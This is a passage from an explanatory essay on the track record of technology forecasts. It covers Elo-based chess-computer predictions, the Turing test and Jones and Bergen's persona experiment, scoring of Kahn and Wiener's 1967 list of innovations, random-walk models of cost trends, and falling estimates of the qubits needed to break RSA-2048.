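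By then chess players had a scale. Arpad Elo, an American physicist, devised a rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and the international federation in 1970. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A player rated d points below the opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Suppose a program rated 2,600 plays a champion rated 2,800. Then the rating difference d is 200, 10^(200/400) is 3.16, and the program's expected score per game E is 1/4.16, or 0.24. The program should score about 1.4 points in a six-game match. After each game, its rating changes in proportion to the difference between its actual and expected scores. If the multiplier is 20 and the program wins, it gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points.

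The formula is the logistic curve of section 1 in different units, but chess players can test it. If Anna is rated 200 points above Boris and Boris 200 above Clara, Anna should score 0.91 against Clara, and they can play enough games to check. The formula can also convert a score into a rating lead. Levy's 70% against Chess 4.7 corresponds to a lead of about 150 points, although five games are very few. His 4–0 loss to Deep Thought doesn't give a finite lead, since a clean sweep shows only that the gap was probably large.

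The formula uses only the differences between ratings. If the federation added 500 points to every player's rating, every expected score would stay the same. Ratings can therefore be compared only within a pool of players connected by games. Even a very precise ranking of programs that play only each other doesn't show how any of them would do against a human champion. To make that comparison, forecasters needed programs to play rated people, but programs began to enter human tournaments only in 1967, the year Simon and Newell's forecast ran out.

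### Forecasts from ratings

By the late 1980s forecasters had about twenty years of ratings for machines and a slow-moving threshold, the champion's rating. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that experts on a 1984 conference panel were still divided over whether any machine would ever beat the best human. A sceptic could accept all the ratings and still expect machines to stop improving before they reached the champion's level. That became harder to believe in 1989, when the machines Hitech and Deep Thought beat two respected grandmasters.

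In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the ratings of chess programs and expected a computer to beat the world champion by 2000. He later said that machines had been gaining about 45 points a year and the best humans almost none, which implied that machines would overtake them in 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, about a year earlier than that projection.

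The engineers who built Deep Thought had better information than Kurzweil but made a worse forecast. In *Scientific American* in October 1990, they described plans for a machine roughly a thousand times faster. Because ratings had risen with speed, they expected it to reach a rating of about 3,400, far above Kasparov's, and perhaps to beat him as soon as 1992. The win came in 1997, five years later than they had suggested. Their scale for chess strength was fine, but the date also depended on when they would finish the hardware, which they couldn't predict from a rating trend. Kurzweil's trend was over calendar time, so it already included the usual delays.

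Although one good forecast could be luck, a rating trend limits how wrong a forecaster is likely to be, if the trend continues. A machine that is 360 points behind and gains 45 a year will catch up in eight years. If it actually gains 35 a year, it will take a little over ten years, and if it gains 55, six and a half. Simon and Newell had nothing comparable to limit their error, which came to thirty years.

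Drawing level in rating only makes the match even, so the date of the first win also depends on luck. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3.5–2.5. Taken literally, the second score puts Deep Blue 58 points ahead of him, but over six games the standard error is about 100 points. The match settled the forecast without showing who was stronger. (Deep Blue never held the official title, but I know of no one who would deny Simon and Newell the event on those grounds.)

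The prospect of beating the champion also attracted the money that made it happen. According to the Computer History Museum, IBM started its project in late 1989 for the recognition a win would bring. Deep Blue, the computer IBM built, could only play chess, so its victory was hardly evidence for Simon's 1957 prediction that machines would soon handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

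### Turing's fifty years

Seven years before Simon's speech, Alan Turing proposed a much broader target in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version that became standard, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. The questions can be about almost anything, so a machine that can only play chess will fail.

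Turing forecast that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to play the imitation game so well that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification". This is a lower bar than the one in the game itself, because the interrogator could still be right more than twice as often as wrong.

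Turing had no measurements of machine conversation, so he estimated the storage and programming a machine would need. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought that only a small fraction served the higher types of thinking, so he settled on 10^9. A store of 10^7 was already practicable. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could write about 10^9 digits in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He hoped for a quicker method, and suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. He admitted that he had no very convincing arguments, and that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

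IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* reports that in a BBC discussion in January 1952, Turing expected that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. This is compatible with his other forecast, because a machine that fools three judges in ten for five minutes is much easier to build than one that withstands any questioning, and Turing put at least fifty years between the two.

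In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the test by fooling about a third of its judges. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its gaps in knowledge and flawed English. IEEE Spectrum denies that it passed, which is right by the standard of Turing's game. But about two thirds of the judges identified it correctly, which is within the 70% maximum in Turing's 1950 forecast. Turing had also said on the radio that the machine was allowed all sorts of tricks to seem more human, and IEEE Spectrum takes this to include posing as a foreigner.

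### The bet for 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, which goes to the winner's chosen charity. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules. A committee of three, made up of one member for each side and one in the middle, appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. The computer has to meet two conditions:

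- At least two of the three judges must take it for a human.
- The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

These rules are far more exact than anything Turing wrote, but they don't specify how many of a session's three or more trials the computer has to pass. This matters because chance plays a large part with three judges. If the judges could not tell the machine from the people and ranked all four candidates at random, the machine would still miss the ranking condition in about 44% of trials.

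Kurzweil based his date on trends in brain research rather than in machines' ability to converse. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he argued that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and that engineers would have the hardware and software to emulate human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. Large language models instead learned to converse from huge amounts of text, so he could win the bet without these trends having contributed much.

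### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the three-party test with modern systems in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and first released their results in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes and then chose which was the person. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages.

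Some of the language models were told that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and were given background such as recent news. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators were paying attention. Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 15-minute games and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

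| AI system | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

If interrogators can't tell a machine from a person, they should judge it to be the human about 50% of the time. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly higher than that in both groups, so interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the actual person. The Prolific interrogators judged ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, to be the human 27% of the time, which is within three points of the rate Turing had forecast for 2000.

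### Whether it counts as a pass

There is a good case for counting the result as a pass if the test means what Turing described. The experiment used three parties, ordinary interrogators and five-minute conversations, and the main result held in fifteen-minute conversations. Because each interrogator had to choose between a machine and a real person, interrogators who tended to believe everyone couldn't inflate the score. Objecting to the persona is fair only if one forbids the tricks that Turing allowed, and Jones and Bergen point out that every AI system needs some instructions.

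They also argue that superficial tricks can't explain the wins, because a machine has to seem more human than half of the people it meets. This seems too strong. The people weren't told to play a slang-using introvert, and Jones and Bergen concede that people given those instructions might have matched the model. If interrogators judge by style, a model with the right style can beat a person who writes stiffly.

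Interrogators mostly judged by style and manner. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, but few did. They had no reward for being right and no practice with feedback. Kapor's side of the bet assumes much tougher questioning. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (KurzweilAI, 2002), he wrote that a computer would have to communicate at least as competently as a person. Two hours with a judge chosen for the purpose would test this far better than eight messages.

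Even with a longer test, it would be unclear what a pass means. Turing expected interrogators to ask for sonnets, sums and chess moves, and failing at them would have given away a machine in 1950. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, one of the better reasons for judging a witness to be human was that the witness didn't know something. To pass, a capable model now has to hide much of what it can do. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, and they expect the results to shift as people's ideas of humans and machines change.

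The Turing test never produced a scale like the chess rating, even though each game has a winner, because the winner depends on the interrogator's judgment and not, as in chess, on the position on the board. The Elo formula can turn any win rate into a rating gap. By that formula, Llama 3.1 with the persona was about 30 points below the undergraduates and about 105 above the Prolific workers. GPT-4.5 gained roughly 275 points when it was given the persona, with no change to the model. A rise in the win rate over the years could therefore come from better machines, better prompts or different interrogators.

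A 2002 forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 therefore came true in 2025 under the five-minute protocol. The bet Kurzweil and Kapor made in 2002 has stricter rules and remains open until a machine meets them or 2029 ends. The rules can be changed if they prove inconsistent with Turing's intent, stated in the rules as determining human-level intelligence. Both men must agree to any change while both are available.

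## One hundred innovations forecast in 1967, and how such forecasts are scored

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list ranges from business computers and satellite television to human hibernation and artificial moons. A hundred forecasts with the same deadline give a success rate, whereas one wrong forecast, such as Simon and Newell's about chess, may be bad luck. Later readers' estimates of that rate range from about 20% to 49%, largely because they disagreed about what the forecasts meant.

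### How Kahn and Wiener made the list

Kahn had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, the US Air Force's research organisation, before he co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how Kahn and Wiener put the book together from five years of the institute's work. An innovation qualified for the list if "a responsible opinion can be found" that it was very likely before 2000. This is a low bar, because one respectable specialist who is sure of an invention is enough to get it onto the list, even if ten others give it only an even chance.

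Kahn and Wiener added that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen. His best evidence is the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range runs from 17% to 83%, so each of the first hundred should have had a chance above 83%. A more modest reading is also possible, since agreeing that something is very likely is different from being certain of it. Even if they gave 90 items a chance of just over 83% and the other ten no chance, they should have expected at least 75 successes.

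They also wrote that the book did not attempt to predict "any particular aspect of the future". Muehlhauser applies this disclaimer to the book's broad scenarios but not to the list. This seems right, because the list's title includes "very likely".

### Eight judges and a five-point scale

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities judge the hundred items independently. They gave a 1 to a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 to a good one that had come true, a 3 to something that might still happen, a 4 to a wrong prediction and a 5 to an absurd one. An item counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the items met that threshold.

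This scale is ordinal, and averaging it can give odd results. If six judges rate an item 2 and two rate it 3, the average is 2.25 and the item fails, although three quarters of the panel think it happened. If four judges rate it 1 and four rate it 3, the average is 2 and it passes, although half the panel think it hasn't happened. This happens because the difference between 1 and 2 measures how impressive the forecast was, while the difference between 2 and 3 measures whether it came true. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such ratings is technically improper but guesses that it made little difference overall.

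The judges agreed most on plainly worded items, such as direct satellite broadcasts to homes. They agreed least on items like new techniques for keeping fit, which almost anything could satisfy.

### Strict and generous readings

Two other people have gone through the same list. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and that another 25% were close. Rantanen (2007), a Finnish engineer and journalist, counted only about 20 successes and put the other 80 down as failures or unclear. Three of the items show how readers can differ this much:

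- "Pervasive business use of computers" came true on any reasonable reading.
- "Multiple applications for lasers and masers" (masers are the microwave equivalent of lasers) goes on to name sensing, measuring, communication, cutting, welding, power transmission, illumination and destruction. On a generous reading it came true, since lasers had many uses by 2000. On a strict reading it failed, because nobody was supplying power by laser or relying on lasers for defence. Albright's panel rated it among the four best forecasts on the list, while Rantanen put it with the failures and unclear cases.
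- "Artificial moons and other methods for lighting large areas at night" failed if it required a moon that cities could use. A generous reader could point to a Russian space mirror that briefly cast a spot of light on Europe in 1993. A very generous one could point to stadium floodlights, which already existed in 1967.

These differences can determine whether Kahn and Wiener's forecasts score well or badly. The Brier score, a standard way to grade probabilities, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener gave every item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their score is 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45.

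| Who scored the list | Share that came true | Brier score if each item had a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rantanen | about 20% | 0.65 |
| Albright's panel | about 45% | 0.45 |
| Hines, clear successes only | 49% | 0.42 |
| Hines, with near misses | 74% | 0.22 |

On the first three counts, the forecasters did much worse than someone who said 50% every time, and on the last they did slightly better. The last count overstates their accuracy, since Hines himself refused to accept near misses, so the criticism that they were overconfident is still correct. But calculating how overconfident they were requires first deciding what "multiple applications" means.

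Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Muehlhauser was studying forecasts, also paid for a separate scoring of the book. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found that 12 of the 32 forecasts her team verified from *The Year 2000* had succeeded, or 37.5%. Her rule was different from Albright's. A forecast for a single year succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side. For a forecast made in 1967 about 2000, that is 33 × 0.3, or about ten years, so the event had to happen between roughly 1990 and 2010. An invention that arrived in 1980 would fail, though Albright's judges could pass it, and one that arrived in 2008 would succeed. (If a forecast gave a range of years, her team used that range.)

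Her team also drew on the whole book, so some of the 32 forecasts may not come from the list. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 54%. Her figure is compatible with Albright's but does little to confirm it.

### Did measurable trends make the difference?

Albright sorted the items into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in each of the other fields. He attributes this to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing and communication, which were already visible in 1967 and made accurate long-range forecasts possible.

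The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, saw the same pattern in the institute's 1967 forecasts. They were right about fax machines, pagers and instant credit and banking systems, but very few of the predicted innovations outside electronics had arrived.

His examples also weaken Albright's explanation, because transport had a strong trend in 1967 too. In 1939 people normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner, and by 1969 a jet took six hours. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected giant supersonic airliners, as Kahn and Wiener did, but in 1999 the crossing still took about six hours. Albright could tell which trends would be sustained because he was writing in 2002, and a forecaster in 1967 didn't have that hindsight.

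Kay points out that Kahn and Wiener expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central computer. They didn't foresee that processing would become cheap enough for everyone to own a machine, though falling costs should have suggested it. So their success in computing probably owes less to careful extrapolation than to the speed of the field, which made even loosely argued forecasts come true. Some of the computing forecasts were also easy, since large companies were already using computers in 1967.

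### Larger samples of old forecasts

One book is a small sample, and several researchers have tried to assemble larger ones. Mullins led a review for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. Six of eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a random guess. Forecasts from numerical trends did best, and short-range forecasts did better than longer ones.

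In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues analysed an earlier sample of about 300 forecasts from the same project. They tested nine attributes, including the method, the technology and the type of publication. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Expert forecasts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, and quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about when. They also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why from their data.

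Military forecasts show a similar pattern. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, assessed predictions from the 1990s about warfare around 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high, and much higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects. Both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which has an interest in long-range forecasts being useful, so their high overall rating deserves some caution. That interest less easily explains the gap between the two kinds of technology.

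Mullins's 2018 study covered only forecasts of ten years or more, on economics, population and energy as well as technology. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, verified 435 and used 423 in the statistical tests. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 49% of the time, scenarios 31% and expert opinion 17%. She calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time.

She concludes that every method beat guessing, but her test can't show this. She assumed that each method was at least as good as a guess, then looked for strong evidence against that assumption. Failing to find such evidence is weak support for any method, especially expert opinion, which scored below the guess.

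The comparison between methods is also weak because it relies heavily on two sources. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND report that used the Delphi method, which the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes as several rounds of anonymous questionnaires, with a summary of everyone's answers shared between rounds. Half of the trend forecasts came from one United Nations study of urban and rural population. Most of the people who will live in a city in twenty years are already alive, so these forecasts may have done better because of their subject. Rantanen cites two Japanese government forecasts from the 1970s that did somewhat better than RAND's experts, with 26% of 588 topics realised in one and 21% of 549 in the other.

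Mullins also found that forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded about as often (37%) as forecasts of 10 years (34%). Her 30% rule helps to explain this, because it allowed a 10-year forecast to miss by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. Similar success rates therefore mean that the errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. The shorter forecast is still better for someone who needs to know the date to within three years.

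### Luu and Karnofsky on futurists

The programmer Dan Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check. He gave Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others made predictions that he found too vague or too far ahead to score. He argues that the poor forecasters applied one big idea to everything and never studied their past mistakes, while the better ones, such as the engineer Steve Yegge, who got 50%, knew their subject in depth. Luu admits that he picked the better ones from memory, which could bias the comparison.

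Holden Karnofsky reached a milder verdict in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He was answering the objection that long-range forecasts have too poor a record to be worth making. At his request, Arb Research scored old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Excluding ambiguous predictions, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's came true, and about a quarter of Heinlein's did.

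They graded different people, so both could be right. But the choice of grader seems to affect the score even more than the choice of futurist. Peter Diamandis, an admirer of Kurzweil, credited him with 86% accuracy based on a Wikipedia list, while Luu checked the list from that time and got 7%.

The score also depends on how scorers count ambiguous forecasts. Suppose a futurist made 100 predictions, of which 35 were right, 40 wrong and 25 ambiguous. The success rate is 47% if scorers leave out the ambiguous ones, 35% if they count them as failures, and 60% if they count them as successes.

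Luu and Karnofsky also asked different questions. Luu wanted to know whose way of thinking to trust about the next 10 to 50 years, which requires a good record. Karnofsky wanted to know whether such forecasts are worthless, so getting nearly half right over several decades is a respectable result. It would answer his question better if we knew how hard the predictions were, because anyone can get a high score by choosing safe forecasts. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for betting against other people's bold claims. Muehlhauser has the same complaint about *The Year 2000*. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each item was, so we can't tell which successes were surprising.

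Luu's account of Kurzweil also includes a forecast that failed even though its measure, years of life expectancy, was undisputed. Kurzweil, who had done well by extrapolating chess ratings, wrote in 2001 that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil had rounded the trend up and then assumed that it would accelerate, so his forecast was not a continuation of the actual trend.

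### Cost trends as a random walk

Forecasters who extend a trend usually give a date without saying how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out what the error should be and tested it on historical data for 53 technologies. They treated the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift. Every year the logarithm of the cost, y, changes by a fixed average amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock n:

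y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n.

The shocks carry over into the following year. If a shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive than expected, the next year's fall starts from that higher price.

Suppose a forecaster has m years of past changes and wants to know the cost t years from now. There are two sources of error. The first is the shocks still to come. If each has variance K², then t of them have variance tK². The second is that the forecaster doesn't know the drift and has to estimate it by averaging the m past changes. That average has variance K²/m. The forecaster applies the same mistaken drift t times, which multiplies the error by t and its variance by t². Adding the two gives

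error variance = K²(t + t²/m).

With ten years of data, m = 10, the formula gives these values:

| Years ahead, t | Future shocks, t | Wrong drift, t²/10 | Total, in units of K² | Typical error, in units of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 33 | 33 | 108.9 | 141.9 | 11.9 |

The last column is the square root of the one before it. If the typical yearly shock is as large as the average yearly improvement, a five-year forecast will typically be off by 2.7 years' worth of progress and a ten-year forecast by 4.5. At ten years, the yearly shocks and the error in the estimated drift contribute equally to the variance. At 33 years, the span of Kahn and Wiener's list, the drift error accounts for over three quarters of it, so a longer record would make the forecast much more accurate.

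Real forecasts are somewhat worse than this. The forecaster has to estimate K from the same short record. If errors are measured in units of that estimate, their variance is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), or about 1.3 with ten years of data. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years. If bad years tend to follow bad years, the errors grow faster than the simple formula implies.

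They tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then and comparing the result with what happened. After they rescaled the errors by the formula, those for different technologies and horizons followed roughly the same distribution. This test is much better evidence than a tally of hits because it checks the stated uncertainty as well as the forecast. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared trends over time with experience curves, in which cost falls as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' forecast errors were similar in size and direction.

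The formula also suggests a better version of Albright's explanation. If a hypothetical technology's cost halves every two years, with a typical yearly shock of 20%, a forecaster with ten years of data would expect the cost to fall about 90,000-fold in 33 years, with a typical error of a factor of 11. The real fall could easily be anywhere from 8,000-fold to a million-fold, so an application that needs only a thousand-fold fall is fairly safe to forecast. For a technology that improves 2% a year with shocks of 5%, the expected improvement over the same period is a factor of 1.9 and the typical error is a factor of 1.8, so an application that needs a doubling has roughly even odds. On this account, the computing forecasts did well because the field improved so fast that it passed most of the required levels by a wide margin.

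The method works with percentage changes, so it needs a quantity that has a true zero and has been measured the same way for years. Dollars per watt of solar capacity qualifies, but a Mohs rating doesn't, nor does a test score in per cent, which can't keep growing at a steady rate near 100. The formula also assumes that the drift continues, so it can't predict a break like the one in transatlantic travel. And it forecasts only a cost, so someone still has to know how low the cost must be before the innovation arrives. Human hibernation accounted for two of the four worst-rated items on the 1967 list, and Kahn and Wiener had neither a quantity to track for it nor a level that quantity had to reach.

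## Quantum computers that can break encryption

People who forecast when a quantum computer will break today's encryption have a quantity to track and a level it has to reach, which Kahn and Wiener lacked for human hibernation. Forecasting is still difficult because the level keeps falling. The estimated size of the machine needed fell twentyfold between 2019 and 2025, and nobody had built one close to even the smaller size.

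Breaking RSA-2048 is a precisely defined target. RSA, a widely used method of encryption, relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply, while no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in reasonable time. In RSA-2048 the product is 2,048 bits long, or 617 decimal digits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm with which a large enough quantum computer could find the two primes. Anyone could check the answer by multiplying them. A correct answer would also be strong evidence that a quantum computer had done the work, as Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*.

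Secrecy could still delay the resolution. An intelligence agency that reads other people's messages leaves no trace like the dust that American aircraft could collect after the Soviet bomb test.

Quantum computers may break elliptic-curve keys before RSA-2048. These keys protect much web traffic and most cryptocurrencies, and they depend on a different problem that Shor's algorithm also solves. Google researchers estimated in March 2026 that a machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits could break Bitcoin's elliptic-curve keys, according to IT Pro's *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat* (2026). The analyst Shaw argues in *Q-Day accelerated timeline across wider attack surface* that this makes the focus on RSA-2048 now misguided.

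### What a qubit count leaves out

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Quantum algorithms manipulate many qubits so that wrong answers tend to cancel out, but slight disturbances to the qubits ruin this process. Factoring an RSA-2048 key takes billions of operations, and estimates of the machine needed usually assume that one operation in a thousand fails. At that rate, a run of 1,000 operations finishes without an error 37% of the time, and a run of 10,000 does so about once in 22,000 attempts.

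Engineers therefore plan to use error correction, which spreads the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over many unreliable physical ones. The machine repeatedly checks whether the physical qubits are consistent with each other, which reveals errors without revealing the data. If the physical error rate is low enough, adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable. Google showed this with its Willow chip, on which a logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best physical one.

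The number of physical qubits is the easiest measure of progress to find. IBM's Condor chip has 1,121, according to Jacobs's *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*. The largest array, built at the California Institute of Technology, uses lasers to hold 6,100 atoms, but UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* notes that it isn't a working computer for the calculations needed to break encryption. Qubit counts leave out error rates, speed and how the qubits connect.

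IBM researchers devised quantum volume to account for the quality of a machine's qubits as well as their number. The machine runs random programs on n qubits, each n steps long. Its quantum volume is 2^n for the largest n at which its outputs pass a statistical check. Each step has about n/2 operations on pairs of qubits, so a program has about n²/2. With one error per thousand operations, a program at n = 45 has about one error on average, and the machine will start to fail the check around that size. It would get about the same score with 50 qubits as with a million, although a million might be enough to break RSA once error correction was running. The test also becomes impractical for large n, because an ordinary computer has to work out what the correct outputs look like.

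The number of logical qubits is the closest measure of what factoring requires, but it leaves out how long the qubits last. When Mosca and Piani asked experts about reaching 100 logical qubits, one replied that the question was not well defined without the number of steps in the program (*Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*). Pappalardo and colleagues' design needs similar numbers of logical qubits to break RSA-2048 (1,433) and Bitcoin's elliptic-curve key (1,462), but RSA takes three days and the Bitcoin key an hour. This is because each run for RSA uses 13 times as many of the most resource-intensive operations, and the attacker needs about ten runs instead of one.

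Ivezic (2026), in his review *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, proposes tracking how many logical qubits a machine has, how many operations they can perform before failing, and how many they can perform per second. These measures cover what the simpler counts miss, but they don't combine into a single scale, and a machine can be ahead on one and behind on another.

The size of the largest number factored so far may be a poor measure of progress. Pappalardo and colleagues argue that toy problems, such as factoring a 128-bit number, make some parts of the algorithm irrelevant. They suggest as a milestone a related 512-bit problem that ordinary computers can already solve. To solve it, a quantum computer would need every component of the RSA-2048 attack but only 208 logical qubits. Solving it on a quantum computer would therefore be a much better warning than a record for factoring small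 numbers.

### From 20 million qubits to under a million

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that an attacker would need 20 million physical qubits for eight hours. It assumed a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its nearest neighbours, an error rate of 0.1%, and a round of error correction every microsecond. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) kept the same assumptions and estimated that the attacker would need under a million qubits for less than a week. The reduction in qubits therefore came entirely from better use of the same hardware.

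Part of the reduction in qubits came from changes to the arithmetic. Shor's algorithm multiplies numbers as long as the key, and researchers widely assumed that this took at least 2,048 logical qubits for a 2,048-bit key. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher cut the number of logical qubits to a little over half the key's length by calculating with small remainders and keeping only an approximation of the result. Their method needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney reduced the 2 trillion by a factor of more than 100. He also stored idle logical qubits more densely and used a more compact way to prepare the special quantum states that Toffoli gates consume.

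The smaller machine takes about five days per run, 15 times as long as the 2019 design. Multiplying qubits by days gives 6.7 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and about 5 million for the 2025 one, so Gidney reduced the number of qubits mostly by lengthening the run. An attacker with a stolen archive would gladly accept the longer run, because building a machine with 20 million qubits is much harder than waiting five days.

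Later estimates also assumed different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) puts the requirement at under 100,000 qubits running for a month, or 139,000 running for a week. It keeps the error rate of 0.1% but uses codes that protect several logical qubits together. These codes need connections between qubits that are not nearest neighbours. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses atoms that lasers can move. Computers built from atoms run slowly, and Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* reports that 26,000 atomic qubits would take about seven months to break RSA-2048.

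The lowest estimate with a short running time is 22,593 "cat qubits" for 3.14 days, from Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the French company Alice & Bob. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit designed so that one of the two main types of error, the bit flip, almost never happens, which leaves mainly the other type to correct. The estimate assumes about one bit flip per qubit in 100 years. The company has reported 44 minutes between bit flips, which is more than a million times shorter. But Pappalardo and colleagues also estimate that 45,000 qubits would be enough if bit flips were about an hour apart, which is close to what the company has measured.

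| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 |
| Gidney | under 1 million | about 5 days | about 5 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | 1 million | 8 hours | 0.33 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | under 100,000 | 1 month | about 3 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 |

Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut* (2026) warns against reading such a list as a thousandfold improvement in hardware, since the rows describe different hypothetical machines. It adds that the cat-qubit paper has not been peer-reviewed and that Alice & Bob has an obvious interest in its conclusion. The first two rows are the safest to compare.

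Specialists have also underestimated how far the requirement could fall. In May 2025 the Oxford physicist Peter Leek thought that Gidney's result was probably the last big gain for Shor's algorithm, and that better error correction might reduce the requirement by another factor of four or five (his comments are in Rambler's *Взлом шифрования с помощью квантового компьютера оказался в 20 раз проще*). Within a year, the Pinnacle design had reduced it by a factor of ten, through better error correction, as he had suggested.

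### What a falling requirement does to the date

If the number of usable qubits doubles every d years, the wait until a machine is large enough is

years = d × log₂(qubits required / qubits usable now).

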